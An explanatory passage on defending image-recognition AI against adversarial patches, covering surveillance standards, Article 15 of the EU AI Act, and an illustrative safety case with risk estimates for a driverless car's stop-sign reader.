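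The IEC 62676 series grades video surveillance systems by security risk. The higher grades require the system to detect tampering, such as covering or turning the camera. This check would not catch an intruder who holds up a picture of a dog, as in the HiddenLayer tests, because the camera stays uncovered and in position. The owner would need to test separately whether the recognition software still reports a person.

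### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article specifically requires measures, "where appropriate", against inputs designed to make a model err, but it does not require that every attack fail.

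A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to give manufacturers something more definite to work towards than the Act's "appropriate". Its scope, published under the title *Artificial intelligence*, repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word, including adversarial examples, and covers organisational as well as technical measures.

The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The duty applies to cameras only if their use is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification and safety components in the management of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A home camera that only reports that someone is at the door is probably not covered.

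Pavlitska and colleagues name automated driving as a high-risk application under the Act, but cars are largely exempt from Article 15 because it does not apply directly to vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules for AI safety components. A manufacturer of stop-sign readers therefore cannot breach Article 15 by ignoring adversarial patches, though later vehicle rules may contain a similar duty.

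The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

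### A safety case for the stop-sign reader

No standard specifies how robust a stop-sign reader must be, so the manufacturer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The following example is for a driverless car in one town district. The car stops if either its camera detects a stop sign or its map shows one. All the numbers are illustrative.

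The top claim is that the car fails to stop for at most two stop signs in every million it encounters.

The safety case assumes an attacker who can alter the sign or the scene in any way and always succeeds in hiding the sign from the camera, but who cannot change the map or enter the car's network. Because this assumption is pessimistic about the camera, the case does not depend on the size of a patch, the attacker's knowledge of the neural network or the strength of any defence, and a better patch would not invalidate it. False stop signs are outside this case and need a separate one.

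| Subclaim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The camera misses at most one unaltered sign in 1,000 | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | Holds only for similar signs, weather and software |
| 2. The map omits at most one sign in 1,000 | A survey of 3,000 randomly chosen encounters, with every sign on the map | The survey ages as the town changes its signs |
| 3. The car stops if either source reports a sign | Tests with each source switched off, and an analysis under ISO 26262 | Fairly strong |
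| 4. Nobody can alter the map data | Authentication and penetration tests under ISO/SAE 21434 | Testers may have missed a way in |
| 5. Attackers are present in at most one encounter in 10,000 | Incident reports and expert judgement | Weak, because many attacks leave no record |
| 6. At most 1% of attacked encounters involve a sign missing from the map | None | The weakest point |

With *c* for the camera's ordinary miss rate, *m* for the share of signs missing from the map, *a* for the attacker's frequency and *u* for the share of attacked encounters in which the sign is missing from the map, the probability that the car fails to stop is approximately

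$$P \approx c\,m + a\,u$$

The first term is one in a million if the camera and the map fail independently. They may not, because a new type of sign could be missing from both the map and the training pictures.

The second term depends on how attackers choose their signs. If they choose at random, *u* is 0.1% and the total is 1.1 in a million. If *u* is 1%, the total reaches the limit of two in a million. If every attacker chose a sign missing from the map, such as a temporary one at roadworks, the total would be about 101 in a million, fifty times the limit. The residual risk is therefore between 1.1 and 101 in a million, and camera tests cannot narrow that range.

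A simple design change would help more than further testing. The manufacturer could bar the car from driving itself through roadworks, or make it stop at every junction in a marked construction zone. Attackers would then have fewer unmapped signs to choose from, although new permanent signs would still be a problem.

### When to reopen the case

The evidence in the table describes one version of the car in one place. ISO includes in ISO/PAS 8800 the collection of field data, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and renewed approval after retraining. For the stop-sign reader, the manufacturer should reopen the case after any of these events:

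- A supplier changes the lens, the image signal processor or the recognition network.
- The car starts to operate in another district, or a map update arrives late.
- The town introduces a new type of sign.
- A researcher publishes a way to alter the map data, or investigators find that someone has done it.
- The camera repeatedly misses a sign that is on the map.

The last event is useful because the car can record it automatically. In a million encounters, the log would contain about 1,000 ordinary misses and, at the assumed attack frequency, about 100 attacked signs. Ordinary misses should be spread over many places and conditions, but a patch causes misses at the same sign until somebody removes it. An inspector could visit that sign, which would give the manufacturer real data for subclaim 5.

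The log cannot provide the same data for subclaim 6. If a sign is missing from the map and a patch hides it from the camera, neither source shows the sign, so the car records nothing unusual.

### Assumptions that nobody tests

Critics object that a safety case can include an assumption that nobody has tested. In the earlier examples, Pai openly stated the assumptions behind the aircraft analysis, and Gleirscher and colleagues did the same for the train, but this did not make the assumptions more likely to be true. In a long document with hundreds of well-supported claims, a reader may also overlook the one claim that has no evidence.

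The objection is justified for subclaim 6, which has no evidence even though the top claim depends on it. As a partial answer, the manufacturer could ask an independent team to try to disprove the subclaim by choosing 300 signs that an attacker might target, without knowing which ones are on the map. If none were missing from the map, the result would support the 1% limit with 95% confidence, but only for attackers who choose signs the way that team did.

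A second team, which knows how the car uses its map, would probably go straight to the nearest roadworks. If it found an unmapped stop sign within an hour, the manufacturer would know that the attack is easy, but still not how many people would want to carry it out. The manufacturer should then mark subclaim 6 "not supported", and would have to change the design or withdraw the top claim.
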